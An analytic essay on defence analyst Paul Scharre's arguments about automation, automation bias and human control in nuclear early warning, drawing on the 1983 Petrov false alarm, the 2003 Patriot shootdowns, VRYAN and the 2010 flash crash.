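# Paul Scharre on automation, speed and human control in nuclear systems

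## Nuclear early warning, the 1983 false alarm and Scharre's reading of it

Paul Scharre is an American defence analyst who studies military automation. He argues that automation can make a nuclear crisis more dangerous even when a person formally makes the decision. Computers have sorted signals from missile-warning satellites and radars for decades, and in many countries software also helps aim missiles and transmit orders. Analysts disagree about how much more of this work to automate and how much the person at the end of the process still contributes.

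Scharre came to the subject from conventional war. He led a reconnaissance team in the US Army's 3rd Ranger Battalion and served in Iraq and Afghanistan. He told TIME magazine that he became interested in military robots in Iraq in 2007, when his unit found a roadside bomb and the disposal team sent a small robot instead of a technician in a heavy suit. Later, as a civilian in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, he led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons. He often points out that the policy does not ban autonomous weapons. He left in 2013 for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and CNAS's *Paul Scharre* page now lists him as its executive vice president.

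Neither of Paul Scharre's two books is mainly about nuclear weapons. *Army of None* (2018) opens with a nuclear false alarm, then turns to drones, missiles, cyberattacks, the laws of war and "flash war", his term for fighting that escalates too fast for people to control. *Four Battlegrounds* (2023) covers the contest between the United States and China over AI, which he divides into data, talent, computing hardware and institutions, according to WashU's alumni magazine. Scharre makes his fullest arguments about nuclear weapons in two shorter, co-written works. These are *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) and a 2024 article with Michael Depp, which the two revisited in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026).

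### How a warning reaches a leader

Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures, sensors and communications through which a state detects an attack and decides on, orders and carries out the use of nuclear weapons. The American version has some 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to one estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025). The early warning system is the part that detects and reports a possible missile attack. Its satellites look for the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and its radars pick up the missile later, once it has climbed above their horizon. Software checks whether the signal looks like a launch, officers on duty assess it, and the report goes up through military headquarters to whoever can order a response. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the existing technology as semi-automated.

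A long-range missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and a missile from a submarine closer to the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2021) on nuclear forces. Detecting the attack, assessing it and sending orders would use up much of the half-hour. Analysts estimate that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, consider the options and choose.

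A state with a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack, can in principle wait to see whether anything explodes before it responds. Submarines at sea and missiles on trucks are hard to destroy all at once, but headquarters and missiles in fixed silos are easier targets. This is why states may want the option of launch on warning, which means firing missiles on a report of incoming attack, before the attack lands. Scharre told 80,000 Hours in an interview that American and Russian forces ought to survive a first strike well enough to retaliate, but that the victim could still be left so much weaker that the temptation to fire early remains. Some analysts outside the US government question whether to keep the option, because the time pressure could lead to an accidental launch, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*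 (2024).

The always/never dilemma underlies the argument over timing. Nuclear weapons are required always to work when their use is authorised and never to work when it is not, but each extra lock against an unauthorised launch can also block an authorised one. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whom Horowitz and colleagues cite, considers it effectively impossible to meet both demands in full. Scharre thinks good automation could help with both, by making orders more reliable and by giving leaders better information sooner.

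Scharre also repeatedly uses two other terms. With a human in the loop, a machine cannot take a given action until a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a warship's air defences switch to automatic because missiles are coming in too quickly. Neither term quite fits the warning officer, who approves a description of what is happening, on which somebody else may later act, rather than a shot. This difference matters a good deal in the case that opens Scharre's first book.

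### The alarm at Serpukhov-15

In 1983 the Soviet Union's ground radars could give its leaders perhaps 15 minutes' notice of an attack. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, describe the new Oko satellites, which watched American missile fields from space, as an effort to extend this to about 30 minutes. The military had formally accepted the system only in December 1982, and Chatham House, the London policy institute, reports that twelve of the satellites had already failed by the time of the alarm. Relations with Washington were also very bad, and on 1 September a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard.

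Shortly after midnight on 26 September, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at Serpukhov-15, the satellites' control centre south of Moscow, covering for a sick colleague. A siren went off, and a red screen displayed a warning that an American missile had been launched. The system reported four more launches within minutes. The computer gave the alert its "highest" reliability rating.

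Petrov's crew checked the equipment and software and found nothing wrong. Readings from other satellites matched those from the first. The operators could also look at the sensor images themselves. Chatham House attributes the lack of visual confirmation to bad weather, while Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, writes only that the visual check did not confirm a launch. Radar operators told Petrov that they had registered no missiles.

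Petrov had other reasons for doubt. His training had taught him to expect hundreds of missiles in an American first strike. He also doubted the rating. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov*, an interview thirty years later, he explained that a target had to pass 28 or 29 checks to receive it, and he was not sure that this was possible in that night's conditions. He put the odds of a real attack at 50/50, then rang the duty officer at army headquarters and reported a malfunction. When nothing had exploded twenty-three minutes later, he knew he had been right.

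Scharre gives rather too much weight to the radars' silence. In the book he calls it puzzling, as though real missiles would already have shown up. But if the radars could detect warheads only in the last 15 minutes of a flight of about 30, they would also have been silent at the start of a real attack. If Petrov correctly remembered waiting 23 minutes after his call, he probably made it before the radars could have confirmed or ruled out an attack.

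Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden and colleagues worked out that the satellite then on watch, Cosmos 1382, was near the top of its orbit, almost 32,000 kilometres up, and that a line from it through Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, pointed at the sun. So close to the equinox, high clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight straight into infrared sensors designed to detect rocket exhaust, even though the designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle to keep natural background light out. Scharre states the cloud explanation as fact, while Forden and colleagues call it a guess. Later events are consistent with it. A Soviet commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting, and the following year the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the same fields from a different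 angle.

### What Petrov could decide

In the book's introduction, Scharre writes of Petrov's choice, "If he told Soviet command to fire nuclear missiles, millions would die." But Petrov could not tell Soviet command to fire. His duty was to judge a warning and report it, as Scharre himself writes a few lines earlier. The 2019 paper more carefully describes a choice between reporting a malfunction and reporting that an American strike was under way. The BBC's article is also inconsistent about what Petrov did, saying first that he decided not to report the launches to his superiors at all and later that he phoned headquarters about them.

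Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research who has long studied Soviet nuclear forces, describes several steps between Petrov's report and a missile launch. Serpukhov-15 reported to the command post of the early-warning army, which reported to the Air Defence Forces, and they reported to the General Staff. The General Staff would then set up a conference call that probably had to include the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff. If they took the alarm seriously, they could issue a "preliminary command" to activate the channels for a later launch order. This step was necessary because the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order in peacetime. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil, and even then the leaders could choose not to respond.

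Podvig also thinks the computer's alarm had already gone up the whole chain automatically, so that Petrov's call added a human opinion to a machine's report. He concludes that the danger is "somewhat exaggerated", and that people higher up would probably have recognised the alarm as false in any case. "Nobody would've pressed the button," he told Korducki more bluntly in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025).

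Other accounts rate the danger higher. The BBC calls retaliation almost certain, and Chatham House writes that the alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig's account is more convincing because he can describe the procedure that would have had to fail, which the others mostly cannot. Chatham House even accepts that the Soviet posture was probably not launch on warning, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its assessment. Still, Podvig admits that the Soviet record is fragmentary. In an earlier post on the website of the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), which he runs, he grants that nobody knows what would have happened if Petrov had kept silent or confirmed the attack.

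So Scharre's opening claim that "the world almost ended" that night is probably too strong. But this judgment rests on the Soviet habit of waiting for explosions, so it is less reassuring about the present. Since 2020, Russian doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for nuclear use, and a 2024 revision extended this to mass attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig doubts that actual procedure has changed much, but if it has, an error at the bottom of the chain matters more than it did in 1983.

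### What a machine would have done

Scharre's argument requires only a case in which a machine was wrong and a person noticed. The 1983 alarm is certainly such a case, even if the world was not minutes from war. In *Army of None*, he infers that a machine in Petrov's place would have done whatever it was programmed to do, with no understanding of the consequences. In the 80,000 Hours interview, recorded in October 2025, he describes what he thinks the machine would have lacked. Petrov knew that the satellites were new, that new technology of this kind often fails, and that a five-missile attack made no strategic sense. He also understood that a great many people would die if he got it wrong.

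In a way, a machine was already in Petrov's place. An algorithm classified the flashes as missiles, gave that classification its highest confidence rating, and most likely passed the alarm to the General Staff automatically. According to Podvig, the designers were especially proud that computers did the assessing. To that extent, Scharre's question has a historical answer that supports his view.

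But "whatever it was programmed to do" doesn't specify the program. A programmer could have written a rule that a handful of missiles does not count as a first strike, or that no alert gets the top rating until a second kind of sensor confirms it. Chatham House concedes that software could take account of the number of missiles. The harder problem is that programmers cannot list everything that might go wrong. Horowitz and colleagues likewise object that rule-based systems do well in predictable settings but often badly in new ones. Nobody had written a rule for sunlight reflecting off clouds. Petrov did not need one, because he could distrust the whole system without knowing which part had failed. Scharre's argument depends on this reason more than on the others he gives.

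The appeal to stakes is weaker than it sounds, because knowing that millions may die does not tell an officer whether reporting the attack or dismissing it is the mistake that would kill them. Petrov also knew what would follow if he dismissed a real attack, and he told the BBC that every second of delay took time away from the leadership. An officer who felt those stakes just as keenly might have reported an attack.

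Petrov's case is also hard to generalise from. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer. He described himself as the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and he believed that anybody else on that shift would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the outcome depended as much on who happened to be on duty as on human judgement.

Two earlier false alarms offer a little more evidence on human control. In January 1978 the commander of a Soviet radar site, showing off for a visiting party official, ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The warning of a simulated Chinese attack reached the General Staff, and the army command centre cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the supposed impact. In November 1979 someone loaded exercise tapes into an American warning computer. According to an account by the former CIA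 director Robert Gates, reproduced by the National Security Archive, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute from telephoning the president when he learned that other warning systems showed no launches. People caught both errors, though software could also have made the comparison between sensors that exposed the American one.

The closest thing to a measured rate of people catching such errors comes from the mid-1970s, when a technical fault sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an order to go on combat alert. One obeyed, and the rest recognised the order as a mistake. This is somewhat encouraging, but it happened only once, and an order to raise readiness differs from a warning of incoming missiles. These episodes can't be used to estimate how often people catch such errors.

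The software has also changed since 2018, when Scharre wrote that computers fell far short of people in understanding context. That was a fair description of the programs of the time, but today's language models can discuss why a country might or might not fire five missiles, and what would follow from a mistake. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Scharre for 80,000 Hours, asked whether such a system might have judged as well as Petrov did.

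"They might, maybe," Scharre answered. "But how reliably would be the question." His concern is that no one has data on a real surprise nuclear attack, and AI systems often do badly on cases unlike those in their training. By contrast, developers can test a self-driving car on real roads, and they can check a program that spots missile launchers in photographs against what is really there. If a system reported a 70 per cent probability of attack, there would be no record to check that figure against, and any explanation the system gave might not match how it reached the figure. Scharre's cautionary example is VRYAN, a Soviet program of the 1980s that was supposed to estimate the likelihood of an American surprise attack from indicators such as blood bank stocks. KGB officers earned credit for sending in reports, so they sent in worthless data, which the computer used for its estimates.

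This argument is better than the one in the book because it no longer depends on what machines cannot understand, a claim that was bound to become outdated. It still holds if the models improve greatly. It also explains why the obvious experiment, describing five missiles and a new satellite to a language model, fails. The model can give a sensible answer, but the public text it was trained on includes Petrov's story many times.

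The data also cover false alarms but not real attacks. False alarms are plentiful, and by 2000 Russian engineers had more than fifteen years of records of the natural phenomena that set them off. Because there has been no real attack to detect, a program that dismissed every alarm would have a perfect record to date, yet it would be worthless as a warning system. Developers can measure how often a system raises false alarms, which is the "never" half of the always/never dilemma, but they have only simulations to test whether it would detect a real attack, which is the "always" half.

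The same holds for every human officer, which weakens the case for simply preferring people. No one has ever been trained on a real attack, and Petrov's record would look just as good if he were someone who would have dismissed any warning. Scharre argues for keeping people in the job because they grasp context and what is morally at stake, and he presents this as a reason for caution. He has no measurement showing that they do the job better. Petrov had a healthy suspicion of his equipment, largely because it was new and bad. An officer whose system had worked for ten years would have had much less reason to doubt it, and would have been more open to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own judgement.

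## How a person can stay in the loop and lose control

Petrov had reasons to doubt his equipment and a few minutes to act on them. Scharre argues more broadly that a state can keep an officer in Petrov's position, with full authority to reject a warning, and still lose the judgement it put him there to provide. His argument has four steps, which he makes in different works.

A person in the loop starts to lose control when a machine selects and labels the evidence, so that an officer reads "launch" and never sees the bright spot over Montana that was given that label. Depp and Scharre (2024) raise this as an unsolved design problem for nuclear forces in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*. The person then has too little time or information to check the label. This second step comes from *Army of None*, where Scharre writes about conventional weapons and cars. He argues that a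 driver who can grab the wheel of a self-driving car in dense highway traffic has only an illusion of control, particularly if the driver isn't paying attention.

Horowitz and colleagues describe people as slow to trust a machine but, once they do, increasingly willing to defer to it, even against evidence that it is wrong. Because nobody has data on a real surprise attack, as Scharre points out, crews learn to trust a warning system in peacetime without knowing whether it will work when they most need it. Eventually, their approval becomes a formality. Scharre says this of weapons operators in the book, and he and Depp apply it to nuclear forces, where they want people to be more than "unthinking cogs in a machine".

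Kania (2018) made the same case early on, arguing in *The Critical Human Element in the Machine Age of Warfare* that a human "notionally" in the loop is not enough.

The steps can fail separately. An analyst with a free afternoon may check a label even if she trusts it, but an officer with ten seconds can't check anything, however suspicious he is. Scharre's main evidence is a case in which the crews had only seconds.

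### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks and shoots down aircraft and missiles. In chapter 9 of *Army of None*, Scharre describes how Patriots destroyed two friendly jets during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In the first case, the Patriot's computer classified a British Tornado jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado was not broadcasting the signal identifying it as friendly, and the Patriot could not have read that signal because nobody had loaded the codes into its computers. A 22-year-old second lieutenant, fresh out of training, had seconds to decide. Her crew fired, killing both airmen in the Tornado.

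The Army responded by putting Patriots in manual mode against anti-radiation missiles, so that a person had to approve each shot. It left them in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which give less warning, but told units to keep their launchers on standby. On 2 April another unit's system showed an incoming ballistic missile where there was none, probably because interference from a neighbouring Patriot radar had created a "ghost track". The commander ordered the launchers from standby to operate, and two interceptors launched immediately. They hit a nearby US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

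Depp and Scharre write that humans were in the loop for both incidents. Horowitz and colleagues go further and say that the operators kept final authority over firing. That is right for the Tornado, but in the book's account of the F/A-18, a person approved a change in readiness and the machine fired, so the human was on the loop at best. Scharre was more careful in 2018, writing that a person had to order the shot or, at a minimum, take the launchers off standby. The later works should have kept this qualification, because the second shootdown is more worrying for nuclear forces. A commander took what looked like a preparatory step, and an earlier setting turned it into an attack.

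John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the Patriot force afterwards. He described a culture of "trusting the system without question", and an "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation" that in effect handed control to the machine. Scharre accepts this diagnosis and writes that the Patriot crews did not question their system the way Petrov had questioned his.

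Scharre's comparison with Petrov is harsher on the Patriot crews than his own narrative supports. By his account, nothing on the first crew's scope suggested a friendly aircraft, and the second crew "could not have known" that the track was false. Petrov had radar operators to ask and a few minutes to think. Testers had already found that a Patriot could mistake an aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, but the Army had neither fixed the fault nor taught operators about it. A warier lieutenant might have held her fire, but only by risking her own unit. The shootdowns are good evidence that people can't check a machine in seconds without the right information. They are weaker evidence of automation bias than Hawley's findings about the whole force.

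The crews also had reason to trust the Patriots, which engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in that phase of the war and succeeded every time. Scharre counts three friendly-fire cases in twelve engagements, or 25 per cent, but in one of them an American F-16 fired on a Patriot. Excluding that case, the Patriots fired wrongly in two of eleven engagements.

In chapter 10 Scharre contrasts them with the crews of Aegis, the Navy's automated combat system. Aegis captains approve the rules for automatic fire themselves, and in a demonstration he watched, an officer kept a hand on the key that disables the weapons. He presents Aegis as automation supervised by people who don't trust it too much. Such supervision has not always prevented mistakes. In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg fired at two American Super Hornets and hit one, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg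 Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos*, drawing on the investigation, reports that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

### What the experiments measured

The classic laboratory evidence comes from Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick's *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). They had 80 students watch gauges in a simulated flight task while doing other work. Half had a computer aid that flagged events and recommended responses. The gauges were always right, and the aid was very reliable but not perfect. When the aid failed to flag an event, students using it responded correctly about 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for students without it. Of the 40 students with the aid, 39 followed at least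 one recommendation that the gauges contradicted.

These figures show that a second source of information is little use if people stop looking at it. They cover only the moments when the aid failed, so they aren't evidence that people are worse off with an aid overall.

Professional pilots have done no better than students on one version of the test. In a 1998 simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, airline pilots received a false engine-fire message that their other instruments did not support. Every pilot whose response the researchers recorded shut the engine down. Many later remembered other signs of a fire that had never appeared.

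Results from tests in security settings are more mixed. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. Participants could revise their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. In another 2024 study, Colin Holbrook and colleagues had people decide whether figures in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and whether to kill them. When a robot disagreed at random, participants changed most of those decisions to match its advice.

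The European Leadership Network (2026) came closer to the nuclear case by running a prototype crisis simulation with AI-assisted inputs. Its participants included military advisers and behavioural scientists. But the workshop was for discussing how people respond to such inputs, and it produced no error rate to compare with the others.

### Distrust, and what trained crews might do

People can also trust automation too little. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found that people often preferred a human forecaster even after seeing an algorithm outperform one. People also lost confidence faster in an algorithm that erred than in a person who did. Horowitz and colleagues call this a "trust gap" and cite a survey in which troops who direct air strikes tended to prefer crewed aircraft to drones, though other military personnel dispute that finding.

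The USS Vincennes incident is probably another example. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. Kania blames the crew's trust in a system that had misidentified the plane, while Scharre blames human error and thinks more automation might have helped. The Navy's investigation supports Scharre, since the ship's data showed the airliner climbing while crew members reported it was descending.

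In nuclear warning, trusting a machine too much is dangerous when it reports an attack that isn't happening, but when it correctly identifies a false alarm, the danger is that frightened officials won't believe it. Agahi describes machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to weed out false missile tracks, using an object's speed, shape and altitude. Such software can calm a crisis only if people accept its results.

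None of the experiments tested nuclear warning officers, who differ from the participants in ways that probably help. They work in teams, they know their equipment, and American practice calls for confirmation from two independent kinds of sensor. They also deal with false alarms often, which makes it hard to trust the system blindly. A 1980 report by Senators Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater counted 3,703 routine alerts in the American system over eighteen months, or several a day.

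If software removed most of the false tracks before anyone saw them, the officers judging alarms would get less of that experience, and the alarms that remained would be rarer and more convincing. The pilots' results also suggest that professional training doesn't reliably protect people from automation bias, at least when a warning calls for a familiar drill. So some automation bias seems likely among nuclear crews, but there is no good basis for quantifying it.

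### Labels, summaries and raw data

Petrov's satellite had detected a flash of infrared light, and his screen flashed the words "launch" and "missile strike". Horowitz and colleagues point out that such alerts are meant to get an operator's attention but can also make automation bias worse. "Missile strike" included a conclusion about the cause, which Petrov was there to judge, whereas "flash" would have described only what the sensor registered.

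In Depp and Scharre's modern version, software trained to spot a missile being fuelled could report "fueling", which might lead an analyst to look for more information, or "preparing to launch", which is an inference that may not fit the circumstances. Depp and Scharre also ask whether seeing the algorithm's conclusion is enough for operators, or whether they need the data behind it.

A leader with only a few minutes may not know what a plain label such as "fuelling" implies, so somebody has to interpret it. Neutral wording also doesn't prevent alarm. *AI doesn’t need ‘superintelligence’ or evil intent to start a nuclear war* (Slovic and Lin, 2026) describes a hypothetical exercise in which an AI correctly detects that mobile missile launchers are moving, and a worried official, not the AI, interprets the movement as possible preparation.

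A recent conventional case bears on the question of raw data. *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), published by CNN, revealed that in spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. According to the summary in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), a Special Operations Command analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's manifest, and it got the cargo wrong. The analyst then used AI again to put the result into the standard report format, which apparently made it look like ordinary intelligence. Aircraft were already in the air and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying material and stopped the operation.

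The account rests on four unnamed sources. If it is right, several people handled a false claim without noticing the error, and it was found only when someone went back to the evidence. Those officials had time to check, but a president facing an incoming missile might not.

Not every disaster involving military AI fits the pattern. The investigation into the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, traced it chiefly to an analyst's note that people missed and to systems that did not share data, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. Better-connected software might have prevented the strike, although Agahi uses the case to illustrate the danger of relying on AI assessments without verifying the intelligence.

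### A filtered warning in numbers

Two systems could both have a human in the loop and still differ in how many false reports get through, depending on what the display shows. As an invented example, suppose a filter wrongly reports an attack once in every 1,000 cases. A reviewer who sees the raw data catches half of these errors, so one false report gets through in every 2,000 cases. A reviewer who sees only the summary catches 5 per cent, so one gets through in about every 1,050.

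Now suppose engineers improve the filter until it errs only once in 1,500 cases, and the military is impressed enough to stop showing reviewers the raw data. If reviewers then catch only 5 per cent of the filter's errors, one false report gets through in about 1,580 cases, which is more often than before the filter was improved. The filter's error rate would have to fall below one in 1,900 before the change reduced false warnings.

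Adding a second reviewer who reads the same summary would not help much. Even if she independently caught another 5 per cent of the original filter's errors, the error rate would fall only from one in 1,050 to about one in 1,110. The example also leaves out the other half of the always/never dilemma, which is that a reviewer who rejects more false warnings may also reject more real ones.

### VRYAN

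People can also mislead the machine first, as KGB officers did when they fed VRYAN worthless reports. A 1990 study for the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, declassified in 2015, describes the computer model behind the program, which used some 40,000 weighted items of military, economic and political data to express Soviet strength as a percentage of American strength. Soviet officials reportedly considered 60 per cent enough for safety, but by 1984 the figure had fallen to 45 per cent.

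Meanwhile, KGB officers abroad collected signs of an approaching attack. Oleg Gordievsky, who served in the KGB's London station while secretly working for Britain, recalled instructions to count lighted windows at government buildings and to watch the price paid to blood donors, although British donors are unpaid. He and his colleagues did not believe an attack was coming, but they sent alarming reports because their superiors in Moscow wanted them. Those superiors took the reports as confirmation and asked for more.

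Showing leaders the evidence behind a computer's assessment is also a less certain remedy in this case, because the leaders' own fears had produced the evidence. It is less clear how far VRYAN influenced Soviet decisions. In *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020), the historian Simon Miles argues that the effort was still taking shape in 1983 and that later accounts exaggerate Soviet panic that autumn.

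### When the information is accurate

Slovic, a psychologist who studies how people perceive risk, and Lin, a security researcher, think leaders could make serious mistakes even with reliable information. AI can deliver warnings, images and interpretations faster than people can take them in. Leaders may then focus on an immediate goal, such as saving troops, and neglect consequences that are larger but harder to picture. Slovic and Lin also stress "psychic numbing", in which people's feelings don't keep pace with the number of people who would die.

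In one experiment, nearly 3,000 American adults read about a winnable ground war with Iran that a nuclear strike on a city could end sooner. When the strike would kill 100,000 civilians, 31.6 per cent supported it. In a separate group, 27.6 per cent supported a strike that would kill 2 million. When participants later saw both options side by side, support for the larger strike fell to 5.1 per cent, but support for using one or the other rose to 40 per cent, apparently because the smaller strike looked moderate by comparison.

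This matters for any decision-support system, meaning software that gathers or interprets information, or recommends actions, for a human decision-maker. Its designers could make every casualty estimate accurate and still push a leader towards nuclear use by adding a worse option to the list. The experiment did not test AI or national leaders, so applying it to them is an inference, but leaders may be at least as susceptible as the participants. McDermott (2026), in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*, argues that many rulers of newer nuclear states face few institutional checks on biases such as overconfidence. In such a government, an official who challenged the computer's list might also have to challenge a ruler who favoured an option on it.

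## Machine speed and escalation that people cannot stop

In Part IV of *Army of None*, Scharre describes fighting so fast that an official who doubted a computer's advice would have no time to object. His main worry there is a flash war that would begin among conventional weapons or in computer networks and could then escalate to nuclear use, rather than a machine launching nuclear weapons. He calls nuclear command a "niche application" of automation and can picture militaries keeping "a human finger on the nuclear trigger" while they automate a good deal else.

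The argument starts with two rival militaries that let machines return fire because people react too slowly. Each side tests its own machines but can't test them against the other's, because militaries keep their software secret from their enemies. The two sides' machines therefore first interact in a crisis. One fires, perhaps by mistake, the other fires back, and the exchange continues. Researchers who study accidents call this tight coupling, meaning that one event triggers the next with little time or slack for anyone to intervene. By the time leaders learn of the shooting, they have lost ships or people and may not know who started it.

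Heather Roff, an ethics researcher whom Scharre interviewed, worried more about networks of robots than about a single one. She imagined India and Pakistan each giving border patrol machines permission to escalate in self-defence, and linking those machines to other weapons. Scharre adds that a whole fleet could make the same error because every copy of a program has the same flaw, whereas soldiers tend to make different mistakes.

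Altmann and Sauer (2017) had already warned in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons would bring an arms race and make crises less stable. They based this on Cold War experience and on how militaries use remotely controlled drones. Scharre's main addition was an example from the American stock market, where competing machines had already run out of control.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

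Scharre takes his account of the crash largely from the government investigation. At 2:32 that afternoon the fund manager Waddell & Reed began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts are bets on the S&P 500 share index. The firm's program was set to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly resold them, often to each other. This raised the trading volume, so Waddell & Reed's program sold faster.

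In one 14-second period the high-speed programs exchanged 27,000 contracts. The contracts' price fell 3 per cent in four minutes, and the rest of the market fell with it. By 2:45 the Dow Jones index had lost nearly 10 per cent. At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices then recovered quickly. More than 20,000 trades had gone through at absurd prices, some at a penny and others at $100,000. The regulator and the exchanges cancelled the clearly erroneous ones that evening.

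Scharre thinks the same selling program might have done no harm on another day. An example with invented resale figures shows why. For every 100 contracts traded in one minute, the program sells 9 in the next. If other traders resell each of those 9 five times, the total is 54 trades, and trading shrinks from minute to minute. If they resell each one fifteen times, the total is 144 trades, and trading grows. Waddell & Reed could not have learned which would happen by testing its program alone, because the result depended on everybody else's programs.

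Scharre applies three features of the crash to war. A program followed its instructions in conditions its designers had not foreseen, rival programs amplified the result, and it all happened faster than people could follow.

Another of his examples suggests that speed matters less than the word "flash" implies. Two booksellers on Amazon used programs to price the same biology book. One program charged 0.9983 times the rival's price and the other charged 1.270589 times the first one's, so the price rose by about 27 per cent a day until it passed $23 million. At that rate, a $100 book would take more than seven weeks to reach that price. The sellers had plenty of time to step in, but apparently they weren't checking the prices.

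### Rivals who decide badly but faster

Scharre expects militaries, including ones that would rather keep people in charge, to enter an arms race in speed like the one among high-speed traders, who pay to have their servers moved a few feet closer to the stock exchange's. Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" that make decisions faster, even if the decisions are bad.

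Work's question is a good one because it doesn't assume that the machines are better. A military could believe its automated weapons made worse decisions than its officers and still deploy them for fear of being too slow. But bad decisions also lose battles, and a force gains nothing by quickly firing its missiles at decoys or its own aircraft. The pressure to automate is probably strongest where a few seconds determine whether a ship survives, and much weaker where the decision is whether to start shooting at all.

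In *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018), Scharre described where this might lead with a phrase from Chinese military academics, who speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat outpaces human decision-making. In *Hyperwar* (2023), an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*, he expects AI to make the battlefield more transparent and lethal as well as faster, so that forces will need better camouflage and decoys. Greater transparency could make the race worse, since a commander who can't hide his missiles has more reason to fire them early.

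### How far war resembles a market

Bradford Tousley, who ran an office at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, told Scharre that automated trading was a "great analogy" for military automation, but he wasn't worried about a flash war. He said even a hypersonic weapon might need 20 minutes to travel 700 miles, not 20 milliseconds. He made an exception for cyberspace and electronic warfare.

Scharre has since moved quite close to this view. He told 80,000 Hours in October 2025 that cyberattacks could unfold in minutes and an exchange of missile salvoes might take several hours, perhaps ten at most, while even a very fast ground invasion would last days.

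These hours would give leaders a chance to stop, and the historical record suggests that they often take it. According to a commentary from CNAS (2024), Scharre's own think tank, few wars have begun without leaders' authorisation, and rivals tend to find ways out of a crisis. Scharre concedes that there are no real examples of accidental wars. But all of this evidence comes from crises that moved at human speed, so it can't show what leaders would do if they lost a fleet in the first hour.

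Tousley's point is also less comforting than it sounds. A missile may take 20 minutes to arrive, but if nobody can recall it, the decision is final at launch. Machines that patrol close together, such as drone boats in a strait, could do damage much faster. Even the half-hour flight of a long-range nuclear missile leaves a president only minutes to decide.

The bigger difference from a market is that war does lasting damage. A five-second trading pause was enough in 2010 because the companies were worth about as much after the crash as before it, and buyers came back once the selling stopped. Regulators could then cancel the worst trades. Nobody can reverse the sinking of a ship, and no outside body has the authority to halt both navies. A flash war that destroys two armed forces before anyone can react seems unlikely outside cyberspace, but a short burst of automated fire that kills people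 and leaves leaders with a hard choice is much more plausible.

### Scharre's dates and the pace of AI

In the same interview, Scharre forecast isolated uses of autonomous weapons within five to ten years, small swarms in 15 to 20, and something like a battlefield singularity in 30 or 40. He thought the main obstacle was getting the military to adopt the technology. The Air Force still had its drone pilots wear flight suits and sit in ground-based cockpits, and he estimated that the US military was five to ten years behind the frontier of AI.

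Some of Scharre's forecasts already look too slow. He expected AI to be synthesising intelligence reports for commanders in 15 to 20 years, but the false report about a Chinese ship, which an analyst researched and formatted with AI, circulated about six months after the interview. The analyst was one person using a chatbot, not part of a planned system, but the case suggests that soldiers will sometimes use AI before the military procures it for them. Scharre also said that AI models lacked only the software skills to become malware that spreads and adapts by itself, and he declined to guess when they would gain those skills. Models have since become far better at programming, so he was probably right to expect machine-speed conflict in cyberspace first, and it may come soon.

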